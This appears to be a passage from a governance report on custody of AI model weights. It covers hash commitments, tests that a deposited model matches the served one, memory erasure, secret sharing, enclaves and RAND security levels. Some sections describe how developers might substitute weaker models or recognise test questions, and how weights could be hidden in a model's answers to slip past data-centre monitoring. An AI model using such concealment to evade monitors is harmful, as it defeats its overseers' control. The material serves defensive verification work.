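The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The custodian would hash a file of a terabyte or more in blocks and then hash the list of block hashes, so that it could later check one block without reading the whole file.

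A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. Lim and Yong write that a cryptographic commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". If a company registers a hash in March and deposits a matching file in December, the custodian knows that the file is the one hashed in March, but not whether customers were using it then.

Hashes also can't identify altered copies. Converting the weights to another format or rounding them to four bits changes the hash, so an inspector who searched a company's drives for files matching the registered hash would miss a compressed copy that works almost as well as the original.

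### Moving the file

Neither side will want to rely on the other's computer to do the hashing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, get round a similar problem with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. A splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it for tampering. They designed their system for monitoring data centres, but the same part would suit a deposit:

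1. The developer's server sends the registered file down a fibre, and a splitter passes it to two computers, one trusted by each side.
2. Both computers hash the file and compare the result with the registered fingerprint.
3. Both encrypt the file with the same key and check that the encrypted versions match too.
4. Staff from both sides escort the encrypted drives to the vault, where the custodian hashes them again.
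5. The two sides destroy any other storage they used, because the transfer computers briefly held a usable copy.

### Testing that the deposit is the model in service

A developer that wanted to keep its advantage could register and deposit a weaker model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a similar incentive in commercial services. A company selling access to a model with 405 billion parameters could save money by quietly running one with 70 billion, or a compressed version of the larger model. It could also use the substitute for only some answers, or recognise test questions and use the proper model only for those.

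To catch a substitute, the custodian has to run the deposited weights on past conversations and compare the results with the service's original outputs. It should choose the conversations at random after the developer hands over the file. Otherwise the developer could prepare a file that passes on those examples. Lim and Yong measured a related form of cheating, in which someone who can predict the sample keeps changing the evidence until the sample misses the false parts. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

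Even genuine weights won't reproduce every answer exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off and gave 80 different answers.

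Their own method allows for this. At each step, a model gives every possible next token *i* a score, *ℓᵢ*. Common software then adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

A random number generator produces the noise from a starting number, called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. The checker feeds the logged conversation through the weights and finds the token *v* that they would have produced at each point. If the log has token *c* there, the checker records *z*ᵥ − *z*𝒸. The difference is zero when the tokens match, small when rounding has changed a close choice, and often large when a different model produced the answer. The checker then averages the differences over many tokens.

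In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the proper model. With about 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the test detected four-bit quantisation with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1%. A subtler change, storing the model's record of the conversation so far in eight bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the service also saved short summaries of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough to detect four-bit quantisation.

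*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same idea, that rounding errors in honest runs follow a predictable pattern, while substitution or heavy quantisation causes larger errors. But Karvonen and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 90 times larger than the largest of these. Their test was also weaker when the honest runs came from different types of chip. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic version could then no longer reliably detect a small increase in temperature. A custodian should therefore run its test on the same chips and software as the service.

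The test also needs seeds and trustworthy logs, so a treaty would have to require both well before the deposit. A simpler test without seeds measures how likely the logged text is under the deposited model, but it needs about five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, and a cheat can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test that doesn't need seeds. The paper also cites earlier work in which methods that identify a model by its output style failed to detect quantised substitutes.

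To stop the developer from rewriting its logs, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre as it passed. The developer would keep the conversations, and the monitors would keep only the hashes. If the developer had falsified 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 of them at random would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The device is still a design, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

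The custodian would need a secure place to run the test. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, that would run only code both sides had approved. They warn, however, that existing AI chips may not resist a determined state. Cankaya would instead put three separate computers in a sealed room, one trusted by each of the two sides and one trusted by a third party, and release a verdict only if all three produced the same one.

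Cryptographic proofs might eventually let members check a model without having its weights, but they are still slow and incomplete. Lim and Yong divided one run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. These were the two parts that handle the question and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 were false, it would go undetected more than 98% of the time, and detecting it with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. They also had to convert models to whole-number arithmetic. In a separate test on a smaller model, the converted version matched the original's most likely next token only about 85% of the time.

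An honest developer could fail the test because of a software bug. Karvonen and colleagues mention one that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Logs from those weeks might not match even a genuine deposit. Cankaya recommends that the parties agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with more disclosure at each stage, until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating.

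A passed test shows only that the deposit is the model customers were using. The company may have a stronger model that it has never released.

### Erasing copies on known machines

Intake under escrow ends with that test, but under sole custody inspectors also have to visit every machine that held the weights and confirm that no copy remains.

A proof of secure erasure is a method from computer science for checking that a machine has erased its memory. The inspector has the machine fill its memory with random-looking data and then asks for parts of that data back. If the data fills all the memory, nothing else can be stored there. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a simple version in which the inspector sends enough random data to fill the memory and the machine returns all of it.

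A machine could be set up to get the answers from a computer elsewhere, so most early methods required inspectors to cut it off from every network. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, proved that this isn't necessary if the link to the other computer is slow enough. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran the first practical comparison of such methods in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* and found them feasible, but they had cheap internet-connected devices in mind rather than AI servers.

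*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains that the engineering company Amodo Design has begun adapting the approach to AI hardware. The inspector sends a seed, from which the machine computes a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for values from random places in the series and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In that time the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536, so a machine that answers on time must have stored the value.

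The company has tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, and on Nvidia H200 hardware. From those results, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a newer Nvidia server unit, the GB200, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks too could bring the total to over 24 hours. Inspectors have to wipe connected machines at the same time, or the owner could move the weights from one to another.

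The software that does the wiping takes up some memory, which is left unwiped, and the company hopes to keep this below one gibibyte on each unit. That is less than 0.1% of the size of the published Kimi K3 file, but the unwiped memory on about 1,450 units could together hold the whole file, and a large data centre may have more units than that.

Working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so drives are the bigger worry. Flash drives contain spare areas that ordinary software can't see. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to check a deletion on flash memory is to read every physical block, which takes too much time and money to be practical.

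A custodian's simplest option is probably to switch off the machines, check the number of drives against purchase and maintenance records, and shred the drives in front of witnesses from both sides. New drives cost little compared with the AI chips, which the owner can keep. Proofs of erasure would be more useful if the machines must keep running or the owner won't let inspectors open them.

The more sites that have to be wiped, the greater the chance that a copy survives. Suppose a model sits at 20 sites and each wipe has a 1% chance of missing a copy. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real failure rate. The chance that all 20 wipes succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that a copy survives somewhere is about 18%. To bring that down to 1%, each wipe could fail no more than about once in 2,000 times.

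This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. If all the sites used the same flawed software, every wipe might fail together. The chance of any copy surviving could then be as low as 1%, but if the wipes did fail, copies would survive at all 20 sites.

### Copies nobody has declared

None of these methods can find a copy on a machine that inspectors don't know about. If there is a 5% chance that the owner has hidden a copy at another site, perfectly wiping all 20 known sites still leaves a 5% chance that a copy survives. The owner may also have overlooked some copies by mistake, much as forgotten smallpox vials have turned up outside the approved stores.

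In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett of MIRI argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Ordinary training makes deletion harder to prove because it leaves many copies and checkpoints behind. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because training one may take 10,000 or more AI chips while running it takes only a few. This is a strong objection to relying on sole custody after a model exists, but it matters less if the custodian only wants to delay the model's spread by a few months.

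Monitoring a data centre can at least limit how many copies leave it. The design by Cankaya and colleagues would record everything that passed through the wires, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out. It would not detect copies that had left before monitoring began, and it explicitly leaves undeclared computers to other methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that someone could also hide a model in innocent-looking data entering or leaving a cluster. For example, an attacker could hide pieces of the weights in a deployed model's answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used the seed test to look for this. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the test cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false alarm rate below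 1%. In the paper's example of a one-terabyte model on a busy server, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, open-weight models might have caught up with the stolen one.

People may be a better source of information than machines about copies made earlier. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim about AI. Engineers are likely to know about a forgotten backup or a secret server, but a government hiding a copy could tell only a few loyal staff.

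The custodian would have the best chance of a complete list of copies if monitors arrived before training began. They could then record each checkpoint as the developer saved it and watch every exit from the building. If the model already exists, the custodian can honestly certify only that it has accounted for all the copies it knows about.

### Models already in service

A popular model runs in many data centres, some of which may belong to cloud companies rather than the developer. Under sole custody, the developer has to stop offering the model or move it to machines the custodian controls.

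*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from RAND, describes sites that would run a model while protecting its weights, with strict separation between systems and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start with existing technology. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a public chatbot with a huge number of users and frequent software updates.

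Few developers would agree to end a profitable service. This leaves retired, suspended and unreleased models as the realistic deposits for sole custody.

Retired models are the easiest to obtain because they no longer earn much. There may be years of logs for testing them, but their long use may also have left copies in many places. They would be useful for practising the procedure, but locking them up would provide little protection once open-weight models had matched their capabilities.

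A suspended model may be much more valuable. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, and a custodian could have taken escrow copies during the nearly three weeks that Fable was offline. But Anthropic wanted to restore the service, so it would have had little reason to erase its own copies. A company would agree to erase them only if the suspension looked permanent.

Unreleased models are the best candidates for sole custody. They are likely to exist in fewer places, no customers depend on them yet, and they may include models that a developer has decided are too dangerous to release. They are also the hardest to authenticate, because the only logs come from the developer's own staff and tests. The custodian could partly make up for this by picking two successive training checkpoints at random, rerunning the training between them, and checking whether the result nearly matches the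 second checkpoint. The custodian would need temporary access to the training data and code, and the developer would need to have registered the checkpoints before knowing which ones the custodian would choose.

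## Dividing control with keys and shares

Under split custody, several states hold shares of the key to an encrypted model, so none of them can decrypt it alone. The mathematics is decades old and protects a stored model very well, but it gives much less protection to a model in use.

### Locking a large file with a small key

AES-256, a widely used encryption method, uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key regardless of file size, so a single key could encrypt the whole 1.56-terabyte file of Kimi K3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for anyone to try them all.

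The custodian can keep encrypted copies in several countries, so that a fire or a hostile host country can't destroy the only copy. But the key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so RAND's point that a huge file is hard to steal unnoticed doesn't apply to it. Anyone with the key and one encrypted copy has the model, so the encrypted copies still need guards.

The machines that encrypt the weights during the deposit temporarily hold both the key and the original file, which is another reason to destroy their storage afterwards. Under sole custody, a depositor that secretly kept the key would need only an encrypted copy to get its model back.

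### Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting the key into nine pieces would be a poor way to divide it. The key would be incomplete without every piece, so losing pieces could lock the model forever. Each piece would also reveal part of the key. Someone with eight pieces would have only about 28 bits left to guess, which an ordinary computer could do within minutes.

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. To require *k* holders, the person making the shares (the dealer) hides the secret *s* at the place where such a curve crosses the vertical axis:

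*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

The dealer picks the coefficients *a*₁ to *a*ₖ₋₁ at random. "Mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*, a prime larger than any possible secret. Holder 1 gets *f*(1), holder 2 gets *f*(2), and so on. Any *k* holders can work out the curve and find the secret, *f*(0).

Suppose the secret is 19, the prime is 31, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer draws 4 and 6 as the random coefficients:

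*f*(*x*) = 19 + 4*x* + 6*x*² (mod 31)

For holder 2, this gives 19 + 8 + 24 = 51, and dividing by 31 leaves 20. The full set of shares is:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 29 | 20 | 23 | 7 | 3 |

To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by numbers that depend only on which holders are present, and then add the results. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

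3 × 29 − 3 × 20 + 1 × 23 = 50, which leaves 19

For holders 1, 3 and 4, they are 2, −2 and 1, and the sum is 58 − 46 + 7 = 19 again.

Two holders learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that the secret equals 27 plus holder 3's share (mod 31), but that share could be any number from 0 to 30. Each would give a different secret, so all 31 secrets are still equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help them, whereas ordinary encryption relies on the attacker not having enough computing power.

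A real key would need a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶, and a 6-of-9 split would use five random coefficients. Each share would be about as long as the key. The custodian could split the weights themselves the same way, but then every state would have to store a share as large as the whole file.

The basic method assumes that everyone is honest. A dealer knows the secret and could keep a copy, and a holder could spoil the result by submitting a false share. Registering a hash of every share at the start would expose a false one. The states can also do without a dealer. Each state picks a random number and splits it among all the states by Shamir's method, then adds up the shares it has received. The key is the sum of all the random numbers, and each state's total is its share of the key. Nobody knows the key until enough states combine their shares on the machine that encrypts the weights.

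### Choosing the quorum

Suppose that nine states each have a 10% chance of losing whatever they guard to a thief, and that these chances are independent. The 10% is illustrative. If each state held a full copy of the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. With a 6-of-9 split, a thief would need six or more shares. The chance of that is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 9, of:

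C(9, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* states from nine. The total is about 0.006%, or one in 15,600.

The same rule makes it harder to open the model for a good reason. If each state has an independent 20% chance of refusing or being unreachable, four or more will be missing about 8.6% of the time, and the other states won't have enough shares. Changing the quorum trades one risk for the other:

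| Shares needed out of nine | Chance that thieves get enough | Chance that the quorum fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

A custodian that keeps models as evidence can tolerate a high quorum, because investigators can usually wait for a missing state. A custodian that promises emergency access needs a lower quorum. If the quorum is at least six of nine states and four permanently lose their shares, the other five can never open the model. This is an inconvenience under escrow, because the developer still has the original, but under sole custody the model is lost.

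These risks also grow with time. If the 10% is a yearly risk, each state has a 41% chance of losing its share within five years, and the chance that a thief collects six rises to about 11%. The states can reduce this risk by refreshing the shares every year. They share out the number zero by Shamir's method, and each adds its new share to its old one. The key doesn't change, but old shares no longer work with new ones. The thief then has to get six shares in the same year, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.03%, provided the holders delete their old shares.

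### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet's Domain Name System has used quorums like these since 2010. It turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures that let a computer check whether someone has tampered with an answer. Those signatures depend on a single key for the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after this key through its IANA department.

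The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers", who come from separate organisations outside ICANN, to activate a module and stay present while it is active. A separate secret protects the backups, and IANA has divided it among seven other people, any five of whom can rebuild it. Each of these seven must prove once a year that they still have their share.

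There are two sites, near Washington and Los Angeles, each with its own seven officers, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, one of the officers. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a ceremony usually takes place four times a year and provides signatures for three months. Kolkman (2017), a key-holder in Virginia, wrote in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* that all these events were "remarkably uneventful".

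A weights custodian could copy several of these rules, especially the yearly check of shares. If couriers lose track of a device carrying a new root key, even briefly, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it. IANA protects its officers' smart cards by controlling who can reach them, rather than by keeping the PINs secret. Its published policy gives the PIN for every officer's card as 11223344.

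The system's quorum doesn't physically restrain the organisation that runs the site, which would be a serious weakness in a custodian of weights. The officers' cards stay at the site in deposit boxes, and the officers take home only the keys. If too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open on camera. This is sensible for the internet, because expired signatures could cut off many users. But a state hosting weights could drill boxes open too, so states that distrust the host would have to keep their shares at home.

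*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 US government consultation, came closer to international custody than the present system does. It showed several separate operators, each holding a fragment of the root key. The present system has one operator and brings in outsiders as officers.

Getting people together has also been a problem. IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be too slow for many AI emergencies. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) reports that officers had to take part remotely during the pandemic, until 2022. In April 2020, IANA added a procedure for producing signatures further in advance. A custodian of model weights can't do the same, because approving a model's use months ahead would defeat much of the purpose of a quorum.

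### Shared suppliers and shared flaws

The figure of 0.006% is correct only if one state's loss makes another's no more likely. But the nine states might all keep their shares in the same brand of device. If there is a 1% chance that a thief finds a flaw that opens all of them, the risk of theft is about 1%, more than 150 times the original figure. Raising the quorum from six to eight would hardly change that risk.

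The root key shows how easily organisations come to share a supplier. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) announced that the manufacturer of its security modules was leaving the business. IANA had chosen the modules partly because no other viable product had the highest security certification. It could not move a key from them to another company's device. Verisign runs a separate key for the root zone, and its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* confirms that it used the same manufacturer.

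Wessels and Arends recount that IANA had just planned a new root key, which it made later that month on the old devices and then had to retire. In *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), ICANN chose a device from the French company Thales and scheduled another new key for October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the switch to the new key went as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports of effects on some systems. Verisign also moved to Thales, so it and ICANN share a supplier again.

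Nobody stole anything in this case, and discontinuing a product is much less serious than a secret flaw in it. But a flaw in the old devices could have exposed both organisations at once.

Using several suppliers lowers the risk of losing six shares. Suppose three companies each supply three of the nine states, and each company's device has a separate 1% chance of a flaw that exposes those states' three shares. The chance of losing six, including through ordinary thefts, is then about 0.08%. The companies would have to be truly separate, but they often buy the same chips or use the same software libraries. States would also have to write and test their own software for handling shares, or at least not all use the same program.

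Several states can also refuse for the same reason. Five of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan belong to the same intelligence alliance, and any four states can block a 6-of-9 quorum by not taking part. A single quarrel between that alliance and the other four states could leave neither group able to open the model.

### When the keys and the votes disagree

MacAskill's plan for Forethought requires a quorum of key holders to decrypt the model and a two-thirds majority of votes to deploy it or release its weights, and these two rules conflict. With 52% of the votes, the United States can block the majority, but six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model without American agreement. MacAskill suggests Shamir's method as one way to divide the key. If each founder had one equal share, 84 possible groups of six could decrypt the model, and 28 of them would exclude the United States.

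If the other eight founders divided their 15% of the project equally, six of them could decrypt the model despite having only about 11% of the votes. Doing so would break the treaty, but the encryption wouldn't prevent it. The United States and five other founders could also decrypt the model, even though they would have only about 61% of the votes, which is less than two-thirds.

One fix is to make the American share mandatory. The dealer picks a random number *r* and gives it to the United States, then splits *s* − *r* among the other eight founders so that any five can recover it. Opening the model then requires the United States and five others. Weighted shares give the same result if the United States gets four shares, the others get one each, and the quorum is nine of the twelve. The other eight can't reach nine by themselves, and the United States needs five of them.

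Requiring the American share makes access less reliable. If each state still has a 20% chance of being missing, the model can't be opened about 25% of the time, up from 8.6%. The risk of theft falls only slightly, from 0.006% to 0.004%. If the United States lost its share and had no backup, nobody could open the model again. On the same assumptions, an agreement that made both an American and a Chinese share mandatory would fail at least 36% of the time.

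Whether a mandatory American share is worthwhile depends on the custodian's purpose. If the founders mainly want to stop one of their members from seizing the model, they concede little politically by requiring the share, because the United States already has a legal veto. If they want to be sure of access when Washington cuts them off, as it did in June 2026, the share would defeat that purpose.

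The custodian could instead copy the votes exactly, with 100 shares and a quorum of 67. The United States and the eight other founders would together hold 67 shares, so any one founder could block a decision unless other members also had shares. The project would sell 23% of its ownership in stages, and the custodian would have to reissue the shares after each sale that changed the votes. It would probably be easier to write a simpler voting rule and design the keys to match it.

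### What happens when the model runs

All these arrangements protect the weights only while they are encrypted. To run the model, the holders send their shares to a machine that rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of AI chips. Whoever controls that machine may then be able to copy the decrypted weights, and refreshing the shares afterwards would not make that copy unusable.

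The root key avoids this problem because a security module can sign with it internally. Signing is a small calculation needed only a few times a year, whereas a frontier model needs racks of specialised chips that may have to run all day.

MacAskill thinks the United States might reject kill switches that let other founders disable its data centres. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and may destroy its own. Destroying them would reduce the computing power available to a host that seized the site, but the host could still copy the weights and run them elsewhere.

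Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without exposing its weights to the machine's operator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called for demonstrations of shared control by computing on encrypted data, by splitting the network, and by using secure enclaves. Little earlier work had explored any of these methods for this purpose.

### Computing on encrypted or divided data

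Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The result stays encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the original numbers. A host could in principle run a model this way without seeing the weights, and a quorum of states would decrypt only the output.

In secure multiparty computation, each state holds a share of every weight and the states do the calculation together. Addition is easy with Shamir's shares, because adding two shares gives a share of the sum. Multiplication is harder because it doubles the degree of the curve. A 6-of-9 split uses a curve of degree five, so the product has degree ten and takes eleven points to determine, but there are only nine holders. Other protocols avoid this problem, but they require the holders to exchange extra data, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every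 token.

Both methods are slow. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the extra computation at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation. Multiparty computation also needed more than 16 bytes of communication per multiplication. At that rate, a model that used 100 billion weights per token would send more than 1.6 terabytes between the holders for each token. Later methods process whole tables of numbers at once and send much less.

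Cheng (2025), in *OML*, still gives an overhead of around 1,000 times for the best homomorphic encryption software. The software works only with whole numbers, so the weights need rounding, which may make the model worse. Cheng's figure is a round number from lecture slides, and the real overhead would depend on the model and the method. But at 1,000 times, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours. The cost of a thousand tokens, which an old RAND estimate put at less than half a cent, would rise to as much as $5. Inspectors might accept that delay and cost for a few important tests, but a public service couldn't.

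### Splitting the network itself

Martic and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, proposed a method that needs less computation, in which each party holds some of the network's layers. In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. Neither can run the model alone, and the arithmetic is no slower than usual.

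Security depends on how hard the missing layers are to replace. One measure is the cost of retraining the incomplete model to its original performance, divided by the cost of the original training. A ratio near 0 means the missing layers give almost no protection, while a ratio of 1 means retraining costs the attacker as much as the original training.

The experiments used two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, and several programs that had learned to play video games. The researchers replaced one part of a network at a time with random numbers and retrained it, assuming the attacker had all the training data. Both image networks needed about 40% as much training as they had originally received to recover fully. The game-playing programs were harder to restore, partly because they had to explore the games again to gather useful experience.

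The 40% is an upper limit, because the experiment tested only a few retraining methods. Recovering most of the performance often took much less retraining, especially for ResNet50. That network has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. Today's language models have them too, so those models may also be fairly easy to repair. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and 40% of that is about $31 million, which many governments could afford. The experiment was done in 2018 on small image networks, so it is weak evidence about a frontier model, but it gives little reason to expect strong protection.

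Splitting also works badly with a quorum. If nine states each held one part, all nine would have to take part to run the model, and if each had a 20% chance of being absent, they would fail 87% of the time. To let any six states run the model while no five hold all of it, the custodian would have to cut it into 126 parts and give each part to four states. Any five states would then lack exactly one part. Martic and colleagues found that the number of missing weights made little difference to the cost of recovery, but they studied networks with far fewer parts. Five governments that wanted to cheat would probably have little trouble replacing the missing part.

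### Secure enclaves

Scher and Thiergart suggest secure enclaves for testing deposits, and these could also run a model for its users. An enclave is meant to hide data even from the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, which the key holders can check before they release anything.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working demonstration. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, built it with the start-up Mithril Security. The owner of a valuable model lends it to a borrower, who runs it on its own premises but shouldn't be able to copy the weights. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* gives the steps:

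1. The borrower starts an enclave that contains the approved software but no model.
2. The enclave sends an attestation to the owner's server.
3. If the attestation is valid, the two agree on a secret key and the owner sends the encrypted model.
4. Before answering each question, the enclave checks with the owner's server that the borrower has not used up its quota.
5. If the owner turns off that server, the enclave stops answering.

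The quota matters even if the weights are perfectly hidden. Cheng points out that someone who can ask a model unlimited authorised questions can learn enough from its answers to reconstruct what it does.

The demonstration ran a small model for medical images on an Intel processor. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it was too slow for real use and still lacked defences against some hardware attacks. A single owner also controlled the off-switch. For shared custody, the owner's server would also have to require approval from a quorum of states, or whoever ran it could cut off everyone else.

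OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the commercial standard from September 2026, brings the idea closer to current AI hardware. To run a model, a machine first requests a single-use random challenge from a key server. Its processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, then signs a statement that includes the challenge and a fingerprint of the running software. The server checks that the signatures are valid, that the statement is fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates. It then encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can read it.

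OPAQUE says it has done this on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers, but the public evidence is weaker. According to Help Net Security, the standard comes with 91 tests, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows that the software follows the standard, but not that any particular machine can keep a secret.

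Enclaves work well with secret sharing. Each of the nine states could check the attestation on its own computer and encrypt its share so that only the enclave could read it. The key would then exist only inside the enclave, so no official would see it. The states could also require new shares every day, so that the model stopped if too many of them objected.

Daily approval would be unreliable, though. If each state has a 20% chance of being missing, as assumed earlier, a 6-of-9 quorum would fail on about 31 days a year. States could automate their approval, but then each would need a computer that was always online and ready to release its share, which would give hackers more opportunity to steal the share.

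The host remains a more basic problem because it has the machine and plenty of time to attack it. Researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware. One successful attack would be enough, because the other states could withhold their shares afterward but couldn't take back a copy of the weights.

The states would also have to trust the chip makers, since an attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's signing keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China might reasonably suspect that the US government could make one of them sign a false statement. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. The two governments could require attestations from both countries' hardware before releasing the key, but the weights would still have to be in the memory of whichever chips ran the model. Both governments would therefore still want their own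 guards beside those machines.

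## Guarding the site, the network and the staff

No matter how the states divide the keys, someone has to guard the building where they store or run the model. The most detailed guidance comes from research on protecting AI companies against thieves, including foreign spies. A custodian could use much of it, but the researchers assumed that everyone running the building would be on the same side.

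### RAND's security levels

Discussions of weight security usually refer to a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

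The attack methods range from password guessing to a military takeover of the site. Experts estimated how likely each method was to work for different kinds of attacker against an ordinary technology company with basic security. Five of the methods target people, for example through bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired. For a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, the experts put the chance of success above 80% for all five. They counted real progress towards the weights as a success, so a thief might still need other methods to get them out.

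RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Weights kept in a few central places, with two independent layers of defence |
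| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, with four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network and armed guards, with eight layers |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. SL5 also bars everyone, however senior, from working on the system alone. Staff must inspect the equipment frequently, perhaps every week, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. If the system breaks down, they must not relax the rules to get it working again.

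RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore a target based on expert judgement, and nobody has shown that a site meeting it would stop such an operation.

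### Progress towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has been working since March 2025 on how to build such a site. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company decision-makers, data centre operators and chip suppliers among the participants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the project's standard and is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

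The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and chips with new security features. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to it.

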